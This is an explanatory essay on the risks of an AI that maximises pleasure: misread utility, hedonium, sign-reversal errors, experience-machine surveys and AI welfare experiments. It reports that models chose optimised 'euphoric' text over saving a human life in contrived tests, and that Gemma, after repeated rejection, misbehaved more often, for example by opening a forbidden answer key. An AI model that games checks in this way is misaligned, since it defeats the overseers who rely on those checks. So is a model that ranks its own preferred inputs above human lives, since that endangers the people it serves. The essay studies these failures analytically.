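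Suppose the strength of Ruth's choices is her enjoyment of a thing plus an extra pull from wanting it. An afternoon with friends has an enjoyment of 6 and a pull of 1. A button that stimulates her dopamine system has an enjoyment of 1 and a pull of 9. The AI infers from her choices that the afternoon has a utility of 7 and the button a utility of 10, so it gives her the button. She presses it all day and fights anyone who tries to take it away. The AI treats this as further evidence that it was right to give her the button.

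Ruth now wants intensely and enjoys little. This is a second way a maximum can turn out badly. It doesn't depend on premise 4, because the problem isn't a loss of utility, or on premise 3, because Ruth can still think, although she may think mostly about the button.

A joyless state is not necessarily unpleasant, and looking forward to something can be delightful, but wanting can also pull a person towards a state well below the zero point. The rats went back to a stick that hurt them, so an AI that judged the stick's value to them by their behaviour would have provided more sticks.

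A good objection to this story is that if liking adds anything to people's choices, an AI with complete control of a brain should increase both wanting and liking. In the made-up numbers, a button with the same pull of 9 and an enjoyment of 6 would score 15, so a maximiser would build that one instead.

The objection works only if enjoyment adds enough to people's choices for the AI to detect it and doesn't weaken wanting. The cocaine users worked for a dose they could not feel, so choices can show strong wanting without any enjoyment. Enjoyment can also weaken wanting by leading to satisfaction. As Kahneman and his colleagues note, food normally stops being pleasant once people have eaten enough, and a person who is full stops reaching for more. If the AI judges value by effort, it may give Ruth a lower score when she is satisfied and has stopped eating than when she can't stop.

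An AI might also find wanting easier to increase than liking. The dopamine system, which drives wanting, is large, while the hotspots that generate liking are small and fragile, so a crude intervention would probably affect wanting more. A superintelligence with precise tools might have no difficulty increasing liking.

This weakens the earlier reply that Ruth's peak state must be cheerful because she cares how she feels. She may well care, but an AI that watched her press a button might not infer that. Portenoy's patient asked for less access to her stimulator but also demanded it back, and an AI that gives more weight to actions than to requests would have returned it.

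The designers could tell the AI to measure liking separately. The most reliable measure in rats is a facial expression, which has the same problem as Hibbard's smiles. Brain scans might work better, although *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* cites evidence that single neurons in the ventral pallidum carry signals for both wanting and liking. A commenter on the post doubted that the neuroscience would stop people looking for a simple goal. Someone who gives up on maximising pleasure might propose maximising the brain activity that goes with wanting instead.

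### Whether people have a utility function at all

The button example assumes that Ruth has a definite utility function and that the AI misreads its importance. A deeper objection is that she may not have such a function.

Some evidence favours premise 1. *Pleasure systems in the brain* (Berridge and Kringelbach, 2015) reports that very different pleasures activate surprisingly similar brain circuits, which suggests that the brain measures them on a common scale. *What AI Safety Researchers Have Written About the Nature of Human Values* (Turchin and Denkenberger) cites a summary of more than a dozen studies in which the brains of people and other primates represented the value of different goods on one scale. But a person could compare the options in front of them on one scale without having a fixed ranking of every state their mind could be in.

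The cold-water experiments suggest that no such ranking exists. People who remembered two trials preferred the longer one, while people who compared descriptions side by side preferred the shorter one. A utility function gives each trial one number, so it can't rank both first. A defender could reasonably say that people really prefer less pain and that memory misleads them, but that is a judgement about which of their choices to trust.

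Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proved that such judgements are unavoidable. Turchin and Denkenberger explain that he divides a person into a reward function, which describes what they want, and a planner, which describes how they try to get it. Any behaviour fits many combinations of the two. If a man presses a button 1,200 times, at least three explanations predict the same presses: he wants to press it and is acting sensibly, he wants to stop and is acting compulsively, or he hates everything he chooses and plans so perversely that he always gets what he hates.

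More observations don't solve the problem, because the same three explanations can fit every future press. A preference for simple explanations doesn't solve it either. Armstrong concluded that the AI must assume something about how rational people are, and he suggested treating regret as evidence of what they really want. This would help with someone who presses a button every day and wishes every evening that they hadn't. Turchin and Denkenberger object that a person with a disorder that made them regret every choice would give the AI no information.

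People also have conflicting preferences. In another of Armstrong's examples, a man doesn't want to live past 100, but each year he wants to live until the next. An AI that followed his yearly wish would keep him alive past 100, while one that followed his long-term preference would let him die when he wanted to live. He could change his mind at 99, but until then his behaviour doesn't show which preference the AI should follow.

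One explanation for this is that several processes in the brain produce choices. Turchin and Denkenberger report that the AI safety researcher Luke Muehlhauser suggested people have three systems of value. One plans by picturing what will happen, another repeats whatever worked before, and the third reacts almost by reflex. He proposed that an AI should learn only from the one that plans. That would protect Portenoy's patient from her compulsion, if the AI could tell the systems apart, but again somebody has to decide that the planning system's values represent the whole person's.

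Much of what people value also comes from their upbringing and culture, and they keep learning. If the brain stores values as linked habits, feelings and ideas that experience keeps changing, there may be no fixed function for an AI to extract. People's choices also depend on their situation. In a 1973 experiment by John Darley and Daniel Batson, theology students on their way to give a talk passed a man slumped in a doorway. Of those with time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those in a hurry. A utility function could fit this behaviour by giving lateness an extremely large negative value, but few of the students would have agreed that this described their values.

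Kaj Sotala, another AI safety researcher, adds that a utility function leaves out a person's inner experience and handles internal conflicts and changing values poorly. It also provides no way to extend someone's present values to situations they have never faced.

Taken literally, premise 1 is probably false of human beings. This would also undermine premise 2, since a mind with no utility function has no peak state. But it wouldn't make people safe from the AI. A program designed to find a utility function will produce one from whatever data it gets, much as a line-fitting program will fit a line to random points. The AI would then put Ruth in the state that its estimate ranks highest.

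### Why a good approximation can fail at the top

A defender of the approach could reply that the estimate only has to be good enough. Economists and advertisers predict what people will buy without assuming that anyone has a perfectly consistent utility function. Similarly, it is possible to learn that Ruth likes coffee without a complete theory of her mind.

Suppose her true utility from drinking *x* cups of coffee a day is 6*x* − *x*², and the AI has seen her drink between zero and three cups a day. It fits a straight line to these observations and gets 3*x* + 1.

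| Cups a day | True utility | AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 7 |
| 3 | 9 | 10 |
| 20 | −280 | 61 |

Within the range the AI has observed, its estimate is never off by more than 1 and ranks all four options correctly. If Ruth's kitchen never holds more than three cups' worth of coffee, the AI will serve her three, which is the right amount. If the supply is unlimited, nothing in its estimate would make the AI stop, even at 20 cups.

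A more flexible curve would avoid this mistake, but the AI would still be guessing about states in which nobody has seen Ruth choose anything. Her choices also don't show how ordinary life keeps many of her desires in check. Her stomach, her budget and her other wishes all limit how much coffee she drinks. If an AI removed those limits, it could learn little from her earlier choices about what she wanted.

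A maximiser picks the state with the highest estimate, so it tends to pick one that it has overrated, and searching through more states makes this error larger. Suppose a million possible states are all equally good for Ruth, and the AI's estimate of each contains a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The state that looks best will typically appear almost 5 units better than it is. With only a hundred states, it would appear about 2.5 units better.

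A further problem is that an AI that changes Ruth's dopamine system also changes the link between what she chooses and what she enjoys. The AI's estimate relied on that link, so choices that were a fair guide to her happiness before the operation may be no guide afterwards. A shop that learns her taste in coffee doesn't have this problem, because it leaves her taste more or less as it was.

Designers could reduce these risks by keeping the AI within conditions like those in which it learned about Ruth, or by making it avoid states where its estimates are uncertain. The AI would then no longer simply maximise its estimate of her utility. It would also never put her in the peak state that premise 2 describes, because she has never been in a state like it.

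## What would be built by an AI that maximised pleasure itself

Suppose the designers avoid the mistakes described so far. Their AI measures valence correctly in every mind, and its goal is to make the total as large as possible. It can't mistake misery for success, because misery lowers the total. But the goal doesn't specify who has to feel the pleasure, so it doesn't require that anyone now alive be there to feel it.

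### Hedonium

According to the EA Forum's *Hedonium* entry, Carl Shulman introduced the word "hedonium", for matter arranged to produce the most pleasure, in a 2012 essay called *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*

Bostrom's AI with the electrodes would still leave a person to experience the pleasure. In the same book, he describes how an AI could go further and produce pleasure in computers, simulating only the brain's reward circuitry and leaving out memory, perception, language and the planning of action. It could simulate those circuits in only as much detail as the pleasure requires, reuse the results of earlier calculations, and let many minds share the same machinery.

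A rough energy calculation shows why the AI would do this. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. Suppose that the circuits behind pleasure need only 1 watt, and that Ruth and a bare pleasure circuit can both reach a valence of 10. With 20 watts the AI can run one Ruth, for a total of 10, or twenty circuits, for a total of 200. It would choose the circuits even if it had nothing against Ruth, because she uses 19 watts on seeing, remembering and talking, which add nothing to the total.

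An AI making hedonium would leave out any thinking that the pleasure didn't depend on, because thinking uses energy. This differs from the argument with four premises, where thinking disappears because it hurts.

People disagree about what pleasure depends on, and the level view and the change view lead to different kinds of hedonium. On the level view, the AI would put each circuit in its best state and keep it there. On the simplest change view, a circuit that stays at 10 feels nothing, so the AI would have to keep improving its state and would soon reach the ceiling. But the AI could let a circuit climb from 4 to 10, for a gain of 6, then delete it and start a new one at 4. Nobody would feel the drop, because the old circuit would no longer exist and the new one would never have been higher than 4. If valence is prediction error, the AI could instead build circuits whose expectations always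 stay too low. So although the change view makes Ruth's peak state look bleak, it causes few problems for an AI that can build minds from scratch.

Perhaps the best pleasures require a sophisticated mind. If nothing feels better than understanding a proof for the first time, the AI would have to build something that can understand one. It would presumably build whatever could do so with the fewest resources, and show it the same proof again and again, wiping its memory each time.

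### Pleasure without happy lives

People who hope for a future full of pleasure usually picture a future full of happy people. As far as anyone knows, only people and other animals feel pleasure, so the only way to produce more of it now is to improve their lives or create more of them. An AI that could build other things that feel pleasure could produce more of it without doing either.

Many parts of a happy life take a lot of computation to simulate. If 1,000 simulated people live together and each keeps a mental picture of all the others, the AI has to run 999,000 of these pictures. It could avoid this by giving each person a private world with nobody else in it. It could also save the computation needed to simulate a past. Instead of simulating thirty years of friendship to produce one joyful reunion, it could simulate only the reunion and repeat it.

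Hedonium might still contain lives. Pleasure might require consciousness, and consciousness might require memories, plans or a sense of oneself as lasting through time. The most efficient source of pleasure would then be something like a person. But that would be remarkably lucky, since evolution shaped human minds to survive and reproduce, not to produce pleasure efficiently.

Anyone who takes comfort in this possibility accepts that lifeless pleasure would be a poor outcome if it were possible. That implies pleasure isn't all that matters, even if lifeless pleasure turns out to be impossible. A utilitarian could amend the theory so that pleasure counts only when it belongs to something like a life, and an AI with that goal would be much less alarming. But the amendment needs a reason, and the obvious one is that living a life has some value beyond how it feels, which a strict hedonist can't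 accept.

### The case for hedonium

Some people think a well-designed AI should aim for hedonium. They argue that people judge possible futures by familiar signs of value, such as human company and variety, and find it hard to recognise value without them. A shopper who has learned to pick the heaviest melon may likewise pass over a lighter, sweeter one.

Their best example is variety. Dullness is unpleasant, so if endlessly repeating one blissful moment felt dull, those moments would not have the highest possible valence. Anyone who assumes that every moment feels as good as possible and then objects that hedonium is monotonous has counted boredom twice. This is a good reply, because a mind that stays in perfect bliss by assumption would not feel worse over time, as Jangraw's volunteers did while they stared at a cross.

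Defenders also have to show that the value of a future is the sum of the values of its moments. Otherwise a billion copies of one moment might be worth less than a varied life. They argue that variety adds nothing, because a full description of everyone's experiences already includes everything that matters. But a full description also includes the order of the experiences and how they are related, which may affect the value of the whole. Few people would think a shuffled tune is as good as the original, even though it has the same notes.

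The defence also relies on two different meanings of "valence". It is convincing if the valence of a moment is how strongly a person would choose to live it again, because people will obviously prefer moments with more of it. But hedonium contains only pleasant feeling, so the defence leads to hedonium only if valence means how pleasant a moment feels, and people don't always prefer the more pleasant moment. Ruth might rather relive an hour with her dying father than an hour in a warm bath, even though the bath felt much nicer.

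An AI might also produce hedonium because it was trying to do the right thing. Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology, discusses this possibility. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, considers three assumptions:

- there is an objectively true morality;
- any sufficiently intelligent agent can find out what it is;
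- any such agent that knows what it is will act on it.

If all three assumptions hold, a superintelligence might give up a bad goal on its own. But if the true morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, the AI would turn as much matter as it could into hedonium. Everyone would die, because human brains are an inefficient way to produce pleasure. Häggström doubts that all three are true. If any is false, the designers might be able to choose the AI's values, and a designer who believed in hedonistic utilitarianism would have to choose between preserving humanity and maximising total pleasure.

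Häggström quotes a compromise that Bostrom suggested. The AI would convert almost the entire accessible universe into hedonium but set aside one galaxy, perhaps the Milky Way, for people and animals. A hundred billion galaxies would still be devoted to pleasure, so a hedonist would lose about one part in a hundred billion. A strict maximiser would reject this compromise, because it could produce slightly more pleasure by using the last galaxy too. The designers would have to write the exception into the AI's goal, and it would then no longer simply maximise pleasure.

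### Searching for what a language model likes best

Nobody can build hedonium yet, but researchers have searched for the inputs that existing language models most prefer. *AI Wellbeing*, a 2026 Center for AI Safety study by Richard Ren and colleagues, covered 56 models, according to Fortune (2026). It measured "functional wellbeing", or how far a model behaves as though some experiences are good for it and others bad. A model could have this without feeling anything.

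Ren and his colleagues asked models how they felt, had them choose between experiences and between states of the world, and gave them the chance to end conversations. The results of these different methods agreed more closely in larger models. The Center published average scores for common situations, including these:

| Situation | Score |
|---|---|
| Positive personal reflection | +2.30 |
| Intellectual or creative work | +1.32 |
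| Coding | +0.70 |
| Tedious tasks | −0.33 |
| A user in crisis | −1.34 |
| A user trying to make the model break its rules | −1.63 |

Choices between experiences can't show where the zero point is, as with Tomasik's headache scores, so evidence for a zero point has to include something else. The Center for AI Safety reports that its scores correlate with how often models use a button that ends the conversation. This makes the zero more than an arbitrary mark on a scale, though a person may also leave a mildly pleasant conversation because they have something better to do.

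Some of the preferences are odd by human standards. The Center for AI Safety notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro was significantly more averse to attempts to make it break its rules than to learning that a user was being physically abused.

The researchers then looked for inputs with the highest possible scores, which they call euphorics. They used reinforcement learning to write texts that a model would choose in hypothetical comparisons. For images, they started with a 256-by-256-pixel picture and repeatedly adjusted its pixels to make the model prefer it more. They also optimised soft prompts, which are strings of numbers that a model receives in place of words. In contrived settings, models chose the euphoric text over saving a human life.

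The text the search found for one model, Qwen 2.5 72B, begins "Warm sunlight filtering through leaves, gentle breeze". It then mentions children's laughter, fresh bread, soft grass, friends and a loved one's hand, and ends with the word "enough". It describes someone who is content but can still see, hear, smell and touch, which is very different from an empty state or one that any perception would make worse.

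However, it is weak evidence about what a pleasure maximiser would build. Language models learn from human writing, which often describes happiness this way, and the researchers wanted a text that people could read. The text also only describes an experience, so a model that picks it may be choosing the happiest description, as a reader might, without being in the state described.

The images didn't have to make sense to people, who see only noise in them. When the researchers asked models what they saw, the answers included kittens, baby pandas, hearts, a smiling woman with a laughing baby, and smiley faces. The smiley faces make this surprisingly close to Yudkowsky's old example, since the images came from an optimiser pushing a learned measure of something good as high as it could.

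The Center interprets its results more favourably, as a sign that the measures share an underlying cause. The search used only the models' choices, but the euphorics also improved what models said about how they felt and the tone of their replies, without making the models less capable. The Center may be right, but the shared cause could be fairly shallow. All the measures come from the same network, and an input full of pleasant associations might change its choices, reports and tone together.

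The study provides better evidence about optimisation than about feeling. A search for what the models most preferred could lead them to rank a paragraph about sunshine above a person's life, even though the same models scored well on ordinary kindness and creative work. This shows that a model's strongest measured preference can be far from anything its designers wanted, though the comparison was hypothetical and doesn't show that the models would let anyone die.

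### Later studies of valence in models

Asking a model how it feels is unreliable, because developers train it on what to say about itself. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, tried to change a model's internal state without leaving any trace in the text. They averaged the model's internal activity over passages about states such as contentment and relief, and separately over passages about states such as distress and dread. They could then add the difference between the two averages to the model's activity or subtract it, a technique called steering.

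The model then wrote short descriptions of two imaginary zones with meaningless names, "visiting" each six times. In the most careful version of the experiment, it wrote them without steering. Berg and Kaiser then ran the finished text through the model again and applied steering only during the passages about one zone. They then switched the steering off and asked the model which zone to continue in. The text was the same every time, and only the model's stored record of processing it differed. In five of the seven models tested, positive steering reliably made the model favour the steered zone, and negative steering made it favour the other one.

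Researchers use a similar test with animals, which return to places where they have felt good. But the models, unlike animals, showed about as large an effect when the passages described visits by a person called Maya instead of the model. Steering even changed the model's prediction of what Sam would choose, although Sam had never been to either zone. The models seem to have learned that a zone was good, not that they had felt good in it.

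Berg and Kaiser also gave one model, OLMo-2-32B, tools to control the steering. It acted to escape bad states but didn't try to maximise good ones. Under strong negative steering, it used the off switch on about 35% of turns, compared with 4–5% under positive steering and about 7% when the added pattern was random. In one of the turns under negative steering when it used the switch, it wrote that, as an AI, it had no personal experiences. After trying strong positive steering, the model switched it on again in 13.5% of conversations, compared with 10% in an unsteered comparison group, a difference that could easily be chance.

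Some of this work fits the change view. In *How's it going?* (Han, Chalmers and Izmailov, 2026), language models learned to find their way through a maze. The training used an estimate, already present in the models, of how well or badly they were doing relative to their goals. Carver and Scheier proposed that human feelings serve much the same function.

If this signal helps a model notice that it is failing, maximising it could be a mistake even from the developers' point of view. But Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) found in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* that low states do cause misbehaviour. They told the model Gemma 3 27B seven times that its answers were wrong and then gave it a chance to misbehave, for example by opening a forbidden answer key. It misbehaved in 65% of the tests, compared with 49% after seven neutral replies.

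Jhaveri and colleagues also trained the model to have a joyful character. This cut the rise in frustration after rejection by 2.11 points on a ten-point scale, but the model then caught only 24.5% of the errors planted in solutions, down from 40.5%. Training it to solve problems calmly and to find mistakes cut the rise by 1.78 points without making it worse at repairing errors. They conclude that developers should keep these states within a safe range, not make models as functionally happy as possible. *Desiderata for functional welfare experiments on LLMs*, a post on LessWrong, also warns against interventions that stop a model from registering failure.

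The experiment used one model and one training run for the joyful character, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But the result is a small example of the blindness to problems that Pearce described in euphoric mania.

None of these studies shows whether the models feel anything, and Berg and Kaiser doubt that any behavioural experiment could. In *AI Welfare Is Bullshit*, Xiao, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that the process of developing a model also shapes the signs of its welfare, so developers' ordinary decisions can create or remove those signs. Jhaveri and colleagues reply that functional welfare only has to predict behaviour. This is a reasonable defence of their research, but it doesn't address whether a computer can contain pleasure.

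Philosophers disagree about whether something must be able to feel in order to have wellbeing. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, argue that language models with added memory and planning may already have wellbeing, and that this doesn't depend on their being conscious. Veit, in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, replies that consciousness, or more precisely the capacity to feel, is required. A pleasure maximiser would have to settle this question before it built anything. If it judged pleasure by how a system functions, and computers feel nothing, it would repeat the mistake of the smiling faces by filling the universe with machines that only behave as though they are happy.

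### One wrong sign

Shulman also named the opposite of hedonium: dolorium, an arrangement of the universe's resources that produces as much pain as possible. An AI able to make one could probably make the other, since maximising a function and minimising it are almost the same task. If a stray minus sign got into its utility function, the AI would seek the state with the lowest valence as skilfully as it would have sought the highest.

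Suppose that pain takes as much energy as pleasure, which is the question in the title of Shulman's essay. The 20 watts that could run twenty pleasure circuits, for a total of 200, could instead run twenty pain circuits, for a total of −200. If an AI ignored feelings and used the energy to make paperclips, the total would be 0. By this measure, a sign error that made the AI maximise pain would be much worse than a goal that has nothing to do with people.

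The danger comes from getting most of the design right. An AI with an accurate measure of valence, meaning how good or bad an experience feels, would aim precisely at the worst experiences if the sign of its goal were reversed. It could not do this without an accurate measure. A paperclip maximiser with the same error would get rid of paperclips, and the only loss would be some metal.

Both experiments on language models contain small versions of this reversal. The Center for AI Safety ran its search backwards and got what it calls dysphorics. The text it found for Llama 3.3 70B describes being trapped in an endless loop of contradictory instructions, suffering "infinite cosmic loneliness", and begging the reader to stop. The Center advises against scaling up such research by default. In Berg and Kaiser's experiments, changing the sign of one number switched the steering from producing a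 good state to producing a bad one.

In 2019, OpenAI researchers were using human ratings to train GPT-2, an early language model, to write more positive text when a code change accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of a penalty that kept the model close to natural language, so its writing stayed fluent. The raters had instructions to give sexually explicit passages very low scores, so the model learned to write only sexually explicit text. The researchers slept through the training and discovered the problem only afterwards.

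Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor argued in 2017 that AI safety researchers should take outcomes of this kind, which they call suffering risks, as seriously as human extinction. They define these as risks of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, and consider them comparable to extinction in severity and probability. A sign error is one possible cause, but a superintelligence with no interest in feelings might also create suffering minds as a by-product, for instance by running detailed simulations. Sotala and Gloor also think that a superintelligence could help prevent such outcomes, and that people with very different values share an interest in preventing them.

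One reply is that engineers usually catch sign errors. The OpenAI researchers noticed theirs as soon as they looked at the results, and it did no lasting harm. Sign errors are among the easiest bugs to spot because they make a system do the opposite of what it should. A weak AI with its goal reversed would start displeasing its testers on the first day, and they could check the sign directly by asking it to rank a warm bath and a toothache.

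This is a strong reply for errors that exist while the AI is still weak. It is less convincing if the sign changes later, through sabotage or through an update to a system that nobody can switch off. Tests on baths and toothaches also can't rule out a mistake about extreme states. An AI might rank every ordinary experience correctly and still confuse agony with ecstasy in a new kind of mind, just as a good estimate of Ruth's taste for coffee went wrong at twenty cups.

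The acceptable risk depends on how bad pain is compared with pleasure. If they count equally, a gamble between 200 and −200 has a positive expected value if the chance of the wrong sign is below one half, so a classical utilitarian might accept a risk of 10% or more if the only alternative were worth 0. Someone who gives pain a hundred times as much weight would count the bad outcome as −20,000 and refuse the gamble even at a 1% chance of the wrong sign.

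## Whether people want maximum happiness

Suppose the designers correctly make the AI maximise happiness rather than minimise it, and also forbid it to replace anyone with hedonium. The AI keeps people alive, lets them think, and makes their lives feel as good as possible. This future avoids the failures described so far, yet many people would reject it. Philosophers have argued for fifty years about whether they would be right to reject it, mostly using a thought experiment called the experience machine.

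### The experience machine

In *The Experience Machine* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick describes a machine that can give people any experience they want. The user floats in a tank with electrodes attached to their brain, and thinks they are writing a great novel or making a friend. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes a later version, from 1989, in which friendly beings from another galaxy provide the machines and everyone else can have one too. People who choose to plug in do so for life, and forget having done so.

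Nozick expected most people to refuse. If nothing mattered to them except how their lives felt, they would accept, so something else must matter. He suggested that people want to do things as well as experience doing them, to be a certain kind of person, and to be in contact with a reality that is more than a human invention.

Philosophers have mostly used the experience machine to argue against hedonism about well-being, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life better or worse for the person living it. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), Dan Weijers names 28 authors who treated the argument as decisive. But people can want things that aren't good for them, so their refusal to plug in doesn't prove hedonism false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the argument works best as an inference to the best explanation, namely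 that so many people care about reality because it is good for them. The inference fails if something else explains the refusals better.

An AI's designers could draw the simpler conclusion that people's refusal to live in the machine is a reason not to put them there, even if they would be better off inside. But this also assumes that people refuse because of what they value, and not because they misunderstand the offer or dislike change.

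### Why people say no

Weijers gave Nozick's offer to 79 first-year students, and 66 of them (84%) preferred reality, but their reasons weaken this result. About a third of those who refused had rejected part of the story, for example by worrying that the machine might break down. Some said they had responsibilities to others, although Nozick had tried to rule this out by letting everyone plug in. As Rawlette (2010) argues, telling people to ignore something doesn't ensure that it won't affect their intuitions.

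Training in philosophy seems to do little to help people answer the thought experiment on its own terms. When Guido Löhr offered philosophers the experience machine in 2018, 46% of those who chose reality gave reasons that didn't fit the story, compared with 39% of other people. One philosopher, for example, said that a girlfriend would be sad.

People also tend to stick with what they have, which psychologists call status quo bias. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013) cites an experiment in which students were given either a mug or a chocolate bar at random and could swap with almost no effort. About half should have received the one they liked less, but only about 10% swapped. Someone who refuses Nozick's machine may likewise prefer their current life because it is the one they have, rather than because it is real.

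Felipe De Brigard, then a graduate student at the University of North Carolina, tested this by turning the offer round. He told students that their lives so far had been a computer program and asked whether they wanted to be unplugged. He gave each of three versions to 24 students. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education,

- 54% chose reality when they heard nothing about what it was like;
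- 13% chose it when it meant life in a maximum security prison;
- 50% chose it when it meant being a multimillionaire artist in Monaco.

If contact with reality mattered to people as much as Nozick thought, you would expect far more than half to have chosen Monaco. De Brigard concluded that people want to keep the life they know, whether or not it is real. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025) he adds that users of virtual worlds such as Second Life already find meaning there.

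However, the bias works in both directions. Rowland (2017) observes in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that for these students the machine was the status quo. Thirteen of the 24 who heard nothing about reality still chose it over the only life they knew. They may just have been curious, but this looks more like evidence for Nozick than against him. The groups were also very small, and an even split among 24 people is compatible with a true share from about 31% to 69%.

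### Choosing for Boris

Weijers tried to write a scenario in which neither option was the status quo. In it, a stranger has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, without noticing when he moved between them. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He now has to choose one for good. Of 77 students, 55% thought the machine would be best for him.

In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) examines how changes to Nozick's story raised the share of people who accepted the machine from 16%. Removing distractions from the story added about 16 percentage points. Asking people to decide for a stranger, Boris, instead of themselves added another 12, and dividing Boris's past between the machine and reality added 12 more. Weijers concluded that judgements about Boris are not strong evidence for or against hedonism.

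Rowland found a flaw in this test. Boris's life in the machine would be much more pleasant than his life outside, so someone who values reality could still advise him to plug in. Suppose he would get pleasure worth 9 in the machine and 5 outside, and that living in reality is worth a further 3. Life outside is then worth 8 in total, which is still less than 9. A hedonist, who counts only the pleasure, would compare 9 with 5 and give Boris the same advice.

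Rowland therefore rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way. Of 81 people recruited online, 73 said he should choose reality. Seven of the other eight had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that participants had no option to answer that the two lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist believes. Rowland replies that hedonists would have split about evenly between the two boxes, and that only one of the 73 said it made no difference. A more serious problem is that Boris gives up nothing by choosing reality in this version, so even someone who is 99% sure that only pleasure matters should choose it, in case they are wrong. But most participants explained that reality matters in itself, rather than reasoning this way.

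People's answers to the two versions of Boris's choice are consistent if most people give reality some weight and many would trade it for enough pleasure. Hedonism requires that weight to be zero, so a modest form of Nozick's inference still holds. An AI that maximised pleasure would also give reality no weight, so it would move everyone into machines for the smallest gain in pleasure.

### Friends, pills and virtual mountains

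"Reality" may stand for several things that people would miss. In 2018 Weijers offered 140 people a permanent place in a machine where they would meet enhanced versions of their favourite people, and 42% thought they should accept. He told another 101 people that all their family and friends had already accepted places in their own machines and would never be in contact with them again. In this second group, 68% would accept.

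Much of what people wanted from reality, then, was the company of particular people. This is still a wish for more than pleasant experience, because the machine would have given them a perfect imitation of that company. Some respondents may have been thinking of their duties to those people, although Weijers had asked them to consider only what was best for themselves.

In a 2018 study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven, only 29% of people accepted the machine, but 53% accepted a pill that would make them feel just as good. A person who takes the pill still sees the real world and real friends, but feels happier about them than the circumstances warrant. The difference supports Nozick to some extent, since people objected less when they could stay in contact with the world. But it may partly reflect familiarity, since people are more used to pills than to tanks and electrodes.

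The 47% who refused the pill must have had some other objection. Perhaps they wanted their feelings to fit their circumstances, so that a friend's funeral would make them sad. An AI that raised Ruth's baseline mood would be more like this pill than like Nozick's machine.

In *Hedonism, the Experience Machine, and Virtual Reality*, the Oxford philosopher Roger Crisp imagines a virtual-reality machine that many people share. They could make real friends there, and climbing a virtual Kilimanjaro would take as much planning, skill and nerve as climbing the physical mountain. Crisp doubts that being in the physical world matters much in itself. He thinks the machine distracts philosophers from the older and better question of whether anything other than pleasure is good for people, in whatever world they live.

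### How happy people think it is best to be

In *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living*, Krys, Kostoula and colleagues (2024) used two surveys, one of 7,167 people in 41 countries and one of 12,819 people in 49 countries. Participants read statements about being satisfied with one's life and rated how much "the ideal or perfect person" would agree with them. The larger survey used a scale from 1 to 9.

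In that survey, 97% of participants placed the ideal on the happy side of the scale, but only about 15% placed it at the very top. About a quarter were below the maximum but did not want to be happier.

Ideals were highest in countries that are Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD). Across both surveys, a country's score on an index of these five features correlated at 0.56 with its average ideal, and at 0.51 after allowing for how satisfied its people actually were. For example, Latin Americans and north-western Europeans both report high happiness, but the Latin Americans' ideals were significantly lower. Krys and colleagues suggest that north-western Europe's mild climate made life there easier and so encouraged people to aim for happiness, but this is much more speculative than the survey results.

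Rating the perfect person is not quite the same as saying what you want. Krys and colleagues mention the importance of constant self-improvement in Japan. Someone who values this might think that no admirable person is ever completely satisfied, but still welcome more pleasure. Satisfaction with life is also different from valence. Some people avoid the ends of any scale, which would reduce the share who chose the maximum. So the surveys are good evidence that few people admire complete satisfaction, but weaker evidence that people would refuse to feel better.

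Some people are wary of happiness because they think it leads to bad things. Krys and colleagues describe earlier research that found four such beliefs: that happiness brings misfortune, that pursuing it makes a person worse, that having it is bad for the happy person and for others, and that pursuing it is bad for others. An AI could address the first belief by preventing the misfortune, but it would have a harder time reassuring someone who thought that a perfectly contented person would stop caring about others.

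### What people trade happiness for

In a 2012 study, the economists Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Alex Rees-Jones asked people about more ordinary decisions, such as a choice between two jobs. One job paid $80,000 a year and left time for seven and a half hours of sleep a night, and the other paid $140,000 and left time for six. People said which option they would choose and which they thought would make them happier.

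Across all the decisions, the two answers matched about 83% of the time. When people didn't choose what they expected to make them happiest, their choices often reflected a sense of purpose, control over their lives, their family's happiness or their social status.

A hedonist could accept much of this. Parents who give up some happiness for their children's sake may still believe that happiness is what makes the children's lives go well. Social status is a less attractive reason, and someone who gave up sleep for it might later wish they hadn't. A hedonist would find it harder to explain why people give up happiness for purpose or control.

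The 83% also gives the designers of a maximiser little reassurance, because it comes from ordinary choices, like Ruth's first three cups of coffee. Such choices are a poor guide to what people would want in a future where they might lose all control over their lives in return for more pleasure.

Yudkowsky says happiness is only one of the things he values. He recalls the futurist Greg Stock predicting that pills would replace the joy of scientific discovery because they would be much more fun. Yudkowsky answered that he would make sure never to take them, which seemed to surprise Stock.

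He argues that people can enjoy getting what they want without wanting it only for the enjoyment. If he takes an ibuprofen while writing an essay, he will be glad to lose the headache, but that may not be his main reason for taking it. To reduce all values to happiness, someone would have to show that happiness is the *only* thing people care about in each decision, not just that it always plays a part.

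Yudkowsky thinks the full value of a discovery requires both a real discovery and a person who enjoys it. He sees no value in achievements that nobody experiences, and would see no point in a screensaver that made beautiful pictures in a closed room for ever. He also cares whether people reached their situation by their own efforts or because somebody steered them there, even if they could never tell the difference. By that standard, people whose lives an AI had secretly arranged would be missing something, however happy they were.

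This is a clear statement of what one person values, and the surveys suggest that many others would agree. A hedonist can accept that people have such values and still ask why anyone should trust them.

### The case for trusting pleasure

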